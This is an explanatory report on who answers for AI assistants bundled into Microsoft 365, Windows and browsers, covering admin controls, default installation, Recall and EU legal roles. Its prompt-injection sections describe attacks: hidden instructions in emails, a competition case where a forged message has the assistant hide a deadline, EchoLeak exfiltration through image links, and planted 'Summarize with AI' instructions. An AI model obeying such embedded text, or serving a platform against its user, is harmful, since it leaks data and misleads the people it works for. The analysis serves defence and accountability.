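# Who answers for AI assistants built into operating systems, office suites and browsers

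## What a bundled assistant is and who controls which part of it

A bundled assistant is an AI assistant built into an operating system, office suite or browser that an organization obtained for other reasons. Microsoft builds Copilot into Outlook, Word and Windows, and Google builds Gemini into Gmail and Chrome. Both run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions, summarize and draft. An employer may never have chosen to acquire the assistant, which makes it harder to say who should answer when it leaks a customer's data or breaks a confidentiality rule.

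Suppose an accounts clerk at a building firm opens Outlook early in 2026. Her firm pays for Microsoft 365 but has bought no separate Copilot licenses. In summer 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced one-click summaries of single email threads for users without those licenses, on by default. In January 2026 it began to extend the assistant to the whole inbox and calendar. The clerk asks Copilot to summarize last week's emails about a certain customer, a request much like an example in Microsoft's *Chat with Copilot in Outlook*. Copilot returns a paragraph based on messages from colleagues, suppliers and one sender nobody at the firm has heard of.

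Four parties shaped that paragraph. The model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trained the language model, and that training largely determines how the model responds to instructions and how easily it can be tricked. The platform, here Microsoft, picks the models, builds the search and filters around them, and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message. The organization, here the building firm, acts through an administrator, who manages its accounts and settings and decides which staff can open which files. The clerk controls how she words her request, what she attaches and what she does with the answer. If the firm had bought her the add-on license, she could also turn Copilot's access to her work data on or off with a button that, according to Microsoft, is on by default.

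Users can easily miss the distinction between developer and platform because they see only Microsoft's name. It became visible in January 2026, when Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data under Microsoft's contract terms. The Anthropic models were on by default for most commercial customers, but off by default in the EU, the UK and European Free Trade Association countries such as Norway and Switzerland. Administrators in either group could change the setting. *Data access*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, advised Australian government agencies to disable it. A firm can therefore exclude one developer's models if it accepts losing some features, but it can't rewrite the system prompt that Microsoft gives to the remaining models.

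### From the request to the answer

The clerk's request goes first to what Microsoft calls the orchestrator, a program that coordinates the search, the safety checks and the call to the model. Microsoft describes the orchestrator's next step as a search for material through Microsoft Graph, its interface to the mail, files, chats and calendars in the firm's tenant, which is the firm's own partition of Microsoft's cloud. The search runs under the clerk's permissions, so if she can't open the payroll folder, Copilot can't either.

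That rule protects less than it seems to. Copilot can search everything the clerk can open, including folders that a colleague shared too widely and that she has never looked at. It can also search any shared mailbox she has access to, such as an invoice address that accepts mail from anyone.

Next, Copilot joins the text it has found to her request and sends the result to the model as one long prompt. Microsoft calls this grounding, meaning that the model draws on the firm's documents as well as its general training. If web search is on, the orchestrator may also send a few words to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and add the results to the prompt. The model then writes its answer. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, the system logs the prompt and answer, runs its safety checks and returns the answer to the app.

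Besides answering, the assistant in Outlook can flag messages, schedule a meeting or set up an automatic reply. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook* also lists archiving and deleting messages, and creating inbox rules. Microsoft requires that the user either start or approve actions that would change content or send it out of the firm. An email that Copilot drafts stays a draft until the user sends it.

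### When an email gives the orders

The assembled context is the weak point because the clerk's request, the system prompt and the stranger's email all reach the model as one run of text. If the email contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. This is indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft (2025) defines as injecting text that the model "misinterprets as legitimate instructions". The attacker doesn't need direct access to the assistant. He only has to send an email, perhaps with the instruction in white letters on a white background, that someone later asks the assistant to summarise.

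Programmers largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. They learned to mark such input as data, so that the database never executes it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models can't be fixed this way because they have no separate category for data; there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prefer the user's instructions or put markers around outside text, which makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a trusted program into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He also passes on a design rule that a model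 processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Copilot doesn't follow this rule, because it reads a stranger's email with the user's permissions.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 such attacks on 13 models, most of them from 2025. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant for urgent emails, and a forged marketing message in the inbox contains instructions to mark a note about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user gets a harmless-looking summary and misses the deadline. The organizers generally counted an attack as successful only if the final answer gave no sign of it, and 8,648 attempts met that standard. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus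 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike a stranger emailing a user, the attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so these rates are best read as an upper limit for single-step attacks like these.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 made its largest safety gains as an agent in this area. The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and, on a broader test, a 2.0 percent success rate after fifteen tries, down from 5.5 percent for the previous model. This progress came from a model developer, and the building firm benefits only if the platform sends the clerk's request to such a model. Even then, 2 percent is a lot when attackers can send emails for free, and Microsoft advises builders of AI systems to assume that some injections will get through and to design systems that contain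 them.

### Three conditions for a leak

An injection can carry data out of the firm only if the assistant has the three things Willison (2025) lists in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and some way to send information out. The clerk's mailbox contains the private data, and the stranger's email contains the attacker's text.

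Microsoft describes an attack in which the model writes an image link into its answer, with stolen text in the link's address. When the clerk's browser tries to load the image, it sends the text to the attacker's server, without her clicking anything. Security specialists call any such unauthorized transfer exfiltration. Researchers showed that a single outside email could cause this kind of leak through EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers didn't have to do anything.

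This kind of theft fails if any one of its conditions is removed, but different parties control different conditions. The firm can limit what the clerk's account can open, though an assistant that can't see her mail is of little use to her. It can also try to keep outside text away from the assistant, and it has recently gained better options for doing so. Microsoft, as the platform, has to block the routes by which data could leave, because it decides which links and images Copilot may display. Willison observes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking these routes, which leaves the model as easy to trick as before. This approach is sensible because such a block can be what Microsoft calls deterministic, meaning it works every time against the technique it covers, while a filter that looks for suspicious wording catches only some attacks.

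An exit block does nothing for the missed deadline in the competition, where no data left at all.

### Whose instructions count

In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue what the right people intend. For a bundled assistant, it can mean more narrowly that the assistant acts within the legitimate instructions of the organization and its staff, and does not act against their interests on behalf of an outsider or the platform. The stranger's email is the clearest violation. In a milder kind, nothing is stolen, but a supplier biases the advice the clerk gets. Microsoft found 31 companies that had planted hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to make the reader's assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first.

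*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, uses the term "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They are Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its models, and the users. Other people's interests matter too, but their instructions do not have the same standing. If this scheme were applied to Copilot, Microsoft would be the operator and the clerk the user. The building firm, which employs the clerk and runs the mailbox, has no obvious role and can instruct the model only through whatever settings Microsoft chooses to build.

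The other half of the definition concerns the platform's own interests. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical shopping assistant whose platform has told it to favor certain sellers even when they charge more. The assistant works partly for the company that deployed it, and under the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, the lost benefit counts as a harm to the user. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the problem in the relationship between user and developer. He builds on Gabriel and Keeling's model of four parties (AI system, user, developer and society), which includes a type of misalignment in which the system serves the developer at the user's expense. Lange proposes taking the standard from the law of trustees and advisers, under which anyone with discretion over people who rely on them and cannot protect themselves owes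 those people loyalty and care. Companies that share control also share these duties.

A court probably wouldn't treat an email assistant like a trustee, and Lange expects less of a productivity tool than of a companion app. He also writes about individual users who deal with the developer directly, not through an employer. But his reason for wanting such duties also applies to the clerk, who can't see how the system was trained or tested and so can't check that it works in her interest.

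### What "cannot configure" means

Microsoft offers many admin controls, the settings through which an administrator can remove, restrict or log a bundled assistant. The common claim that an organization cannot configure such an assistant is therefore wrong if taken literally, and it conflates three different limits.

Copilot stays in an organization mostly because of Microsoft's defaults. Microsoft has installed the Copilot app automatically on many computers, and the 2025 thread summaries were on by default, but administrators had policies for managing them. An attentive administrator can refuse much of this, but a firm of thirty people whose administrator is also the bookkeeper will probably have whatever Microsoft switched on.

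Behavior is harder for the organization to control, because it can only choose among the settings Microsoft offers. Since EchoLeak, for example, anyone responsible for a tenant has had good reason to want Copilot to ignore messages from strangers. *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), published by Office 365 for IT Pros, a trade publication for administrators, reports that a control for this was in public preview by July 2026, more than a year after the flaw became public, with general release planned for late January 2027. The control is a data loss prevention (DLP) rule, which an organization sets to block software from processing or sending specified data. It hides both old and new outside messages, so Copilot couldn't read email from the clerk's suppliers any more than email from the stranger, and it can treat mail from a sister company as external.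 The administrator can limit the rule to certain accounts, such as those of executives.

A second protection is a filter Microsoft has added to its email security product, which quarantines messages containing injections before they reach a mailbox. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), the filter is on by default for tenants with the product's Plan 2, which comes with Microsoft's more expensive subscriptions. The building firm may well not have Plan 2.

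The vendor can also change the options after the customer has chosen among them. *Privacy and protections*, in a version that does not reflect the January 2026 expansion, describes Copilot Chat without the add-on license as unable to retrieve an organization's files, emails or chats. A firm that had approved the product based on that description would have been running a rather different product a few weeks later, unless its administrator had read the notice and acted on it.

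The organization cannot verify what the assistant does, and this limit matters most for responsibility. It does have some evidence. Microsoft keeps audit logs for 180 days, or up to a year for customers with a premium license. It hired Casaba Security to test nine versions of Copilot, and customers can download an outside vulnerability assessment. Administrators can also run small experiments. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the new DLP rule by asking Copilot about a message from Google and confirming that Copilot could no longer find it. These checks are useful, but the firm cannot learn from them how the filters would handle an email that nobody has thought of yet. An outside test also covers the product only as it was on the day of testing, while Microsoft keeps changing the prompt, the models and the orchestration. After a well-concealed attack, the answer in the logs looks as harmless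 as it did on the clerk's screen.

### The legal names for the parties

EU law assigns these parties two sets of roles. One set comes from data protection law, under which the controller decides why and how personal data is used, and the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When the clerk asks the assistant about a customer, her employer is normally the controller, and Microsoft describes itself as the processor for her prompts and the answers.

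The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems as products, defines the provider as the party that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer as the party that uses the system under its own authority. Under these definitions, Microsoft is the provider of Copilot and the building firm is a deployer, even if nobody at the firm decided to adopt it.

One company can hold different roles within a single answer. When Copilot sends a few words of the clerk's request to Bing, Microsoft says it acts as an independent controller of that data rather than a processor. The queries carry no name or tenant number, but they may include terms from a file she has uploaded, and Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe does not cover them. They fall under an agreement between Microsoft and each user, so for this part of the answer Microsoft contracts with the clerk,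 not the firm.

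## Microsoft 365 Copilot: automatic installation and the administrator's switches

The clerk at the building firm uses Copilot inside Outlook. Her firm may also have received the assistant as a separate program, the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. It appears in the Windows Start menu and lets staff chat, search their cloud files and create documents in one place. Microsoft automatically installs the app on Windows computers that already have Microsoft 365 desktop programs such as Word and Excel, unless an administrator opts out. It does not do this for customers in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

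### Notice MC1152323

Microsoft warns administrators of coming changes in its Message Center, a bulletin board inside the software they use to manage accounts. On September 12, 2025, Microsoft (2025) posted notice MC1152323 there, saying the installations would start in early October and finish by mid-November. It has since revised the notice five times. On November 19, after the original finish date, Microsoft moved the rollout to the first half of December. On March 16, 2026, Microsoft wrote that it had "temporarily disabled" the installations. Computers that already had the app kept it, and administrators who still wanted it could distribute it themselves with tools such as Intune, Microsoft's device management program.

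On June 2, Microsoft announced that it would resume automatic installation of the Copilot app and finish by the end of the month. Neowin's *Microsoft resumes forced Copilot app installation on some Windows PCs* reported a four-stage schedule from June 4 to July 1. On June 15, Microsoft changed the period again, to mid-June through mid-July. The Message Center shows only the current version of a notice, so a firm that later wants to prove what Microsoft told it, and when, has to keep its own copy or rely on an outside archive.

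Microsoft's advice to administrators got shorter between November and June. In November, it named the admin center where they could opt out and suggested warning the helpdesk. In June, it still said they could opt out, but no longer said where. It added that it had identified no compliance considerations and that each organization should review the change "as appropriate", which leaves any legal checking to the customer.

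Microsoft gives the full procedure in its deployment guide. The administrator signs in to the Microsoft 365 Apps admin center, which Microsoft warns people not to confuse with the Microsoft 365 admin center. There she opens the device configuration page, finds the Copilot app under "modern apps" and clears a check box. This takes a few minutes for someone who knows about it, but the building firm's bookkeeper, who also looks after the computers, would first have to learn about it from the Message Center.

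Some firms avoided the app without doing anything. Microsoft delivers Office updates through several channels, some faster than others, and according to the guide just before the resumption, computers on the Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel did not install the app automatically. A firm might have picked that channel years ago because it wanted fewer updates. Microsoft (2026) now recommends ten settings to administrators, including an update channel that delivers Copilot features.

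Customers in the EEA can't turn on automatic installation even if they want it, so a firm in Oslo doesn't have to opt out as one in London or Zurich does. When Microsoft added Anthropic's models in January, it left them off by default in the UK and Switzerland as well as the EEA. Microsoft gives no reason in the notice for exempting the EEA from automatic installation, but the exemption makes it hard to argue that Microsoft 365 needs the app, since millions of people use the same programs without receiving it this way.

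### Why Microsoft paused

Microsoft gave no reason for the pause in the March notice. In the deployment guide it blamed "a technical issue", which it didn't describe.

Several news sites explained the pause differently. Windows Latest (2026) attributed it to customers' anger and said Microsoft was in damage control. Neowin's *Microsoft hits pause on forced Microsoft 365 Copilot rollout* also credited complaints, although in June the site repeated Microsoft's technical explanation. *Microsoft Hits Pause on Forced Copilot Rollout After Enterprise Backlash* (2026), from the now-closed news site The Daily Perspective, reported administrators' objection that having to opt out eroded their control over their own systems. PC Perspective's *Finally Some Good News For Copilot 365 Victims* (2026) speculated that Microsoft might be hoping to sell more full Copilot licenses.

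Only Microsoft knows why it paused the automatic installations, but the resumption fits its account fairly well. Microsoft called the pause temporary from the start, and in June it resumed the installations with the same default and the same exemption for the EEA. If it had been giving in to complaints, it would probably have changed the default. It is also possible that a fault started the pause and bad publicity prolonged it. Windows Latest's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) treated the resumption as a return to old habits after apparent contrition.

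### The Swiss parliament

Switzerland is outside the EEA, and its parliament had a similar dispute in 2026 over Copilot Chat, the version of the assistant available without the add-on license. In *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat*, a guide for Microsoft 365 administrators, Asböck (2026) describes the issue as the default activation of the chat "without explicit control". He cites a report in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ), a Swiss daily. In the headline, the newspaper accused Microsoft of refitting the parliament's computers on its own authority and raised the possibility of confidential documents becoming training data for American AI.

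Microsoft says in its privacy documentation that it does not train its foundation models on business customers' prompts, answers or files. That addresses the worry about training, but the complaint about authority is harder to answer, because Microsoft had changed what the parliament's computers could do with a document and was able to do so because nobody had told it not to.

Fichter (2026), in *Welche Sprachmodelle stecken hinter der neuen "KI" für das Bundesparlament*, writes that she had heard many stories of members of parliament uploading secret committee papers to ChatGPT or Claude, for instance to have them translated. When she asked about rules, the parliamentary services replied that they set none, because members are free in how they exercise their mandate. Unlike an employer, which can forbid its staff to use a chatbot, a parliament's administrators have little authority over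 the people whose computers they manage.

On September 4, 2026, the parliament's administrative body approved a one-year pilot of its own assistant, called PIA. Fichter traces the idea to a demand from the National Council's security policy committee and connects it to the chatbot uploads, not to the dispute over Copilot. Swisscom, the Swiss telecom company, runs PIA and stores its data in Switzerland, at a cost of up to 150,000 francs. Users choose among open-weight models from Alibaba, Google and Mistral. Anyone may download such models and run them on their own machines, so the developers do not see what members type.

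With PIA, the parliament makes several choices that a Copilot customer can't, including which models to offer and who operates them. But it gets a more limited assistant, which can't do thorough web research and which members may use only for papers classified up to "internal", not for confidential or secret ones. Swisscom built the safety features, so the parliament still depends on a supplier for those. According to Netzwoche's *KI-Assistentin "Pia" zieht ins Parlament ein* (2026), the parliament means PIA to supplement its existing tools in particularly sensitive cases, and it has adopted a leaflet on responsible use of AI. Fichter wonders whether members will use PIA at all or go back to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

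### Should the assistant be on by default?

In the notice, Microsoft justifies automatic installation by saying it simplifies access and helps users "easily discover" Copilot's features. This benefits some users, but it is also a sales argument. Microsoft introduces its ten recommended settings as ways to improve "adoption, satisfaction, and retention". One of them pins Copilot to the Windows taskbar.

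The members' uploads suggest a better argument. People who want help from AI will often find it somewhere, and an employee who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account puts it beyond her employer's control. She has less reason to do that if an approved assistant is already on the screen. The University of Lausanne, for example, assures staff in UNIL's *Microsoft Copilot* (2026) that their exchanges stay within the university's Microsoft 365 environment. According to UZH's *Microsoft Copilot*, the University of Zurich allows public and internal data in the free version, and confidential data in the paid one, which costs 18 francs a month.

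Both universities value the protection of a work account, but they had to work out for themselves what it covers. Lausanne bans medical records and confidential personnel data from Copilot, while Zurich sorts data by license. Collab365, which sells Copilot training, objects in *Microsoft resumes default Copilot app installs on business PCs* that organizations used to have time to set data rules and habits of review before the app arrived. With automatic installation, staff may see the app before anyone has told them what they are allowed to put into it. An organization can still write the rules afterwards, but by then some people will have formed habits.

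The protection also depends on which account a person uses. In September 2026 Microsoft was preparing to roll out a new unified Copilot app, which accepts personal accounts as well as work accounts. An employee could therefore open the approved app on a company computer and use it outside the company's tenant. Administrators can prevent this with tenant restrictions, which limit the accounts people can sign in with on a device. Asböck (2026) tested them in *Restricting the new Copilot desktop app with Entra ID Tenant Restrictions* and advises trying them on a small group first, because they also affect sign-in to Teams, Word, Outlook and the Edge browser. A user who tries a personal account gets a generic error or an endless sign-in loop, with no explanation that the employer has blocked the account. The version he tested for managed Windows computers was still a preview.

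These arguments support making an approved assistant available. They give much less support to installing it without asking, since an administrator who wants the app can distribute it with Intune when she chooses, as Microsoft suggested during the pause. Automatic installation mainly changes the outcome in organizations where nobody would have made a decision. Some of their staff will be better off with Copilot than with what they used before, but these organizations are also the least likely to have corrected the file permissions that limit Copilot's searches. Asking the administrator once and waiting for an answer would keep most of the benefit. Microsoft would presumably get fewer users that way, which is one reason bundling also interests competition authorities. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2026) confirms that the UK's competition authority was investigating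 Microsoft's business software in June 2026.

### Turning things off

In September 2026, Asböck described two ways for an administrator to remove Copilot Chat. The simpler one is to treat Copilot as an app in the Microsoft 365 admin center and restrict it to certain users or groups, or to nobody. Everyone else loses the chat, and the administrator can add a link explaining why. But in tenants that have not moved to Microsoft's newer system for managing apps, the chat still appears in Teams and doesn't work. Asböck also found error messages in places where Microsoft had overlooked that Copilot was built in.

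The other way applies to staff with the paid license. The administrator removes one component of the license, "Microsoft Copilot with Graph-grounded chat". The chat then relies mainly on the web and has only limited access to the organization's data in some apps. The paid features in Word, Excel and Teams keep working, including automatic meeting summaries. Asböck calls this a curious configuration and expects helpdesk calls from people who are labeled basic users in the chat window even though their employer pays for the premium version.

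He presents the option to disable the chat as new, but some organizations seem to have done something similar before. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a German university, changed its terms of use for employees and guests on February 2, 2026. In *Copilot*, the university refers people who could no longer see Copilot Chat to the new terms and to a training course on generative AI.

The table shows the main controls as Microsoft (2026) and Asböck describe them, along with the recommended settings and the audit logs. The last column shows what an administrator still has after switching each item off.

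| Control | Default | Who can change it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic installation of the app | On outside the EEA | Administrator | Copilot Chat in Outlook and on the web |
| Copilot Chat | On | Administrator, for chosen users or everyone | An inactive entry in Teams in some tenants, and some error messages |
| Chat's access to organizational data (paid license) | On | Administrator, through the license; user, with a button | Copilot in Word, Excel and Teams; limited data access in some apps |
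| Web search | On unless restricted; Microsoft recommends it | Administrator | Answers based on training and on the organization's data |
| Browsing inside the app | On | Administrator | Web search, which has its own setting |
| Cowork actions | Each user decides | Administrator, or the user if the administrator sets nothing | Answers and drafts |
| Microsoft's own agents, such as Researcher | Available unless restricted | Administrator | Ordinary chat |
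| Audit log | On, with records kept for 180 days | Administrator; up to a year with a premium license | Feedback and diagnostic data for Microsoft, under a separate setting |

The separate Copilot app that comes with Windows has its own removal policy, available since April 14, 2026. Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026) sets three conditions for removal: the user did not install the app, the user has not opened it in the last 28 days, and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app is also on the device. The policy therefore leaves the Microsoft 365 Copilot app in place, and opening the separate app even once delays its removal by four weeks. Other AI features in Windows, such as Recall, which takes regular screenshots, have their own settings.

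### An unconfigured policy at the building firm

Cowork is a part of Copilot that carries out tasks for the user instead of only answering. The policy CopilotCoworkToolActionsEnabled lets administrators decide whether Cowork may take actions. If the bookkeeper has never heard of the policy, it stays "not configured", and each employee finds a switch on the app's Settings page. The clerk might turn it on to save time while her colleague leaves it off. What Cowork may do with the firm's accounts then depends on each employee's choice rather than on a decision by the firm.

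The bookkeeper can enable the policy, which lets Cowork act for everyone, or disable it, which stops Cowork from acting for anyone. Employees can't override either setting, so if he enables the policy, the clerk's cautious colleague can't turn Cowork off. Microsoft doesn't let the firm turn Cowork off by default and leave employees free to turn it on. The policy also covers only Windows, although the policy on browsing covers Macs too.

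When a firm leaves the policy unconfigured, it is unclear who is responsible for what Cowork does. If Cowork sends a customer's file to the wrong person, the firm will find it hard to say that the clerk acted without permission, since it left the choice to her. The clerk can fairly reply that she used a switch her employer's software showed her, and Microsoft can rightly point out that it gave the firm a policy to configure. A firm that wants to avoid this argument should configure the policy, even if it decides to allow the actions, so that somebody has made the decision on its behalf.

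The same page describes a policy for component updates, the small updates that Microsoft sends to parts of the app. They are on by default. If the administrator disables them, Microsoft still installs any update it considers critical for security, and updates to components that contain no executable code or don't significantly change how the program behaves. Microsoft advises against disabling the rest, because that could delay security fixes.

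This exception is reasonable. A firm that blocked a security fix by mistake would expose its own customers, and few administrators could judge a particular fix. But Microsoft decides what counts as critical, so it keeps part of the decision even with this switch. The switch also covers only software on the firm's computers. Copilot's model and system prompt are on Microsoft's servers, so the firm can't refuse changes to them.

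### What the switches do not reach

Microsoft lists on that page all three group policies for the app, which cover browsing, component updates and Cowork actions. None of these policies or the other controls in the table lets a customer change how Copilot behaves once it is running.

The system prompt is the clearest example, because the building firm has nowhere to write an instruction that applies to every chat. It might want Copilot to warn staff whenever a summary relies on a message from outside the firm, or to treat every email about changed bank details as suspicious. Either would be a sensible precaution against fraud and would take only a sentence to write. The firm can use Microsoft's tools to build a separate agent with its own instructions, but the clerk then has to remember to open that agent instead of the ordinary chat.

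The settings above also do not let an organization adjust what the assistant refuses to do. A law firm may find that it refuses to summarize a violent crime, while a school may find that it too readily writes a frank assessment of a pupil. Both can tell staff what to avoid, as Lausanne does with medical records, and hope that staff comply.

Microsoft also decides how Copilot's own filters detect injected instructions. An administrator can hide outside email from Copilot, but can't make the filters stricter. The administrator's switches also depend on Microsoft's code, and a fault in that code led Copilot to process emails that customers' data loss prevention (DLP) rules had excluded.

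Finally, the organization can't choose when the model changes, because Copilot customers get a new model when Microsoft introduces it. Lausanne warned its staff in September 2026 that the options in the model menu "change without notice". A company that buys a model directly from a developer can usually choose a dated version and test the next one before switching, at least until the developer retires the old one.

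Features can also disappear. On April 10, 2026, Derbyshire County Council in England told Copilot Chat users that they would lose the assistant in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote on April 15 (*Changes to Copilot Chat*, 2026). The council said that the aim was better performance and reliability and that its own AI policy had not changed, which suggests that Microsoft made the decision. Losing a feature is less worrying than gaining one that reads email, but staff who had built the assistant into their work had only five days to adjust.

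### Whose instructions the model follows

Model developers have published rules about whose instructions their models should follow, and these rules give a large role to the business that writes the system prompt. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the "developer" (the business that builds a product on the model), and then those of the user. By default, text in attachments, quotations and search results has no authority, so the model should treat any instruction there as information about the document.

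Anthropic's January 2026 constitution sets out a less strict ranking but leads to a similar result. It says the model should treat the business, which it calls the operator, rather like a trusted employer and follow its reasonable instructions even without an explanation. Operators can restrict what users may do or give them more freedom, but they can't turn the model against users' basic interests, for example by having it collect their data illegally. Along with this authority, operators accept Anthropic's usage policies and take on responsibility for appropriate use of the model in their products.

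Suppose the building firm had bought access to a model directly and paid a programmer to connect it to the mailbox. The firm would be the developer in OpenAI's scheme and the operator in Anthropic's. It could put its warning about bank details in the system prompt, and the model would be supposed to apply it to every request the clerk made. The firm would also have to answer for much more, including the defenses against prompt injection, which a firm of thirty people would almost certainly build worse than Microsoft does.

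Microsoft is the operator of Copilot, so the firm's instructions carry much less authority there. If the clerk types the firm's confidentiality policy into the chat, it counts as a request from a user. If Copilot finds the policy in a document while searching the firm's files, it counts by default as information, with the same standing as the email from the stranger. This rule is sensible for a model that can't reliably tell a company policy from a forgery.

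Both documents describe what the developers aim for, and a model may fall short of it. Microsoft also puts its own search, filters and prompts around the models. But neither document prevents Microsoft from passing on a customer's instructions. Anthropic expects that operators can tell the model that some users have more authority than others, and a platform could handle an employer's standing instructions the same way.

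There are good reasons to limit such instructions. Some administrators would write bad ones, and an employer might use them to have the assistant report on its staff. Microsoft would find it harder to test a product that behaved differently in every tenant. A field that accepted only additional restrictions would avoid most of these problems. The building firm could then require a warning about changed bank details but could not weaken any of Microsoft's safeguards. A customer who lost money to a forged invoice could reasonably ask the firm whether it had required the warning.

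## Assistants in operating systems: Windows Recall and the European Parliament's devices

Copilot in Outlook can search the mail and files that the clerk at the building firm has permission to open. Windows displays everything on her screen, including her bank's website and a message from her doctor. An AI feature built into the operating system can therefore collect much more about her, and about anyone whose name appears on the screen.

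### Recall before its release

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, laptops with a chip that can run AI models without the internet. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds, analyzes the text and images in it, and stores the results on the laptop. If a clerk remembers reading a quote for roof tiles but not whether it was in an email, a PDF or a chat, she can describe it and Recall will show her the saved picture of her screen. Microsoft intended to turn Recall on by default.

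Before the launch, security researchers found that Recall's database was unencrypted and that any app on the computer could extract it, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*. Recall processed its screenshots on the laptop and never sent them to Microsoft's servers, but this did not protect them from spyware already on the machine. Spyware normally has to wait for the user to open something valuable, but with Recall it could have copied a record of what they had opened in the past. Administrators could not have added the encryption themselves, so a firm's only option would have been to keep Recall off.

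Microsoft made Recall opt-in, then postponed it in June 2024. In January 2025, according to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, it was still available only as a preview for Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows. The wider release followed that spring. Outside researchers had done the checking that customers couldn't do, luckily before most customers could get Recall.

In the rebuilt version, described in the current edition of Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, users must turn on snapshots themselves and prove their identity with Windows Hello, by face or fingerprint, before viewing them. Windows encrypts the snapshots and ties the keys to the user's sign-in, so a colleague with another account on the same laptop can't read them. A filter, on by default, discards snapshots in which it detects potentially sensitive information.

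A year after the relaunch, Alexander Hagenah, a researcher who had broken the original version, got into the new one too. He needed only an ordinary Windows login, without administrator rights, and didn't have to break the encryption. Microsoft replied that Recall was working as designed. That may well be true, since this kind of encryption mainly protects against other users and thieves. But a firm deciding whether to allow Recall should assume that malware running under an employee's account might get her Recall history. For now this affects few firms, because fewer than 10 percent of Windows 11 computers can run Recall.

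### Recall on a work computer

Microsoft removes Recall from managed work computers by default. To offer it, an administrator must set two policies, one that makes Recall available and one that lets users save snapshots. Each employee then chooses whether to save snapshots, and the administrator cannot start them for her or view them. Microsoft is much more cautious here than with the Copilot app, which it installs automatically, and these restrictions protect staff from their employer as well as from outsiders.

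The building firm may not benefit from that default. Microsoft counts a computer as managed if it runs the Enterprise or Education edition of Windows, or if it runs another business edition and the firm manages it centrally, has joined it to a company network or uses a volume license. If the bookkeeper bought the laptops in a shop and set each one up by hand, they are probably unmanaged, and the clerk can turn on Recall without asking him. If a customer later wants to know what information the firm holds about them, the bookkeeper can't search the clerk's snapshots and would have to ask her to do it.

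Larger customers can also limit how long Windows keeps snapshots, to between 30 and 180 days, and list apps and websites that Recall should leave out. These policies work only in the Enterprise and Education editions. Without a time limit, snapshots stay until they fill the storage that Windows has reserved for them. Microsoft admits that parts of an excluded website can still appear in snapshots when another page embeds them or when the browser shows its history.

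In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) began extending data loss prevention rules to Recall. These rules let an administrator keep a window with protected content out of a snapshot while Recall saves the rest of the screen. Microsoft gives an example from its own staff's use of Recall, a salary spreadsheet that "never becomes part of the snapshot". The feature is off by default, so an ordinary customer gets this protection only if someone has written the rule.

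Microsoft is also testing a less intrusive app that stores only what the user selects and doesn't record the screen, as Huculak (2026) describes in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*. It may not replace Recall, though, since a German news report from November, *Windows 11* (2026), predicts that Microsoft will change Recall and then offer it more widely. OpenAI now has a similar feature, Computer History, which Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity* compares to Recall. An administrator who blocks Recall in Windows still has to deal with similar apps separately.

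### Agents that click and type

Recall only records what is on the screen, but in October 2025 Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* described a more powerful kind of Windows feature, agents that click, type and scroll through a user's programs. It warned that malicious content in a document or on the screen "can override agent instructions" and lead to stolen data or the installation of malware. BGR's *Microsoft Issues Warning To Windows 11 Users* quoted Microsoft's advice to turn the features on only "if you understand the security implications", which few people at a building firm would.

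The setting is off by default. Only someone with administrator rights can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the computer. Windows gives each agent its own account and a separate workspace, so the agent's actions can be distinguished from the clerk's. The agent can ask for access to six of her folders, including Documents and Downloads. In later test versions, she can choose to always allow access, decide each time, or never allow it. An agent with access to both her private files in Documents and strangers' attachments in Downloads meets two of Willison's three conditions for a leak.

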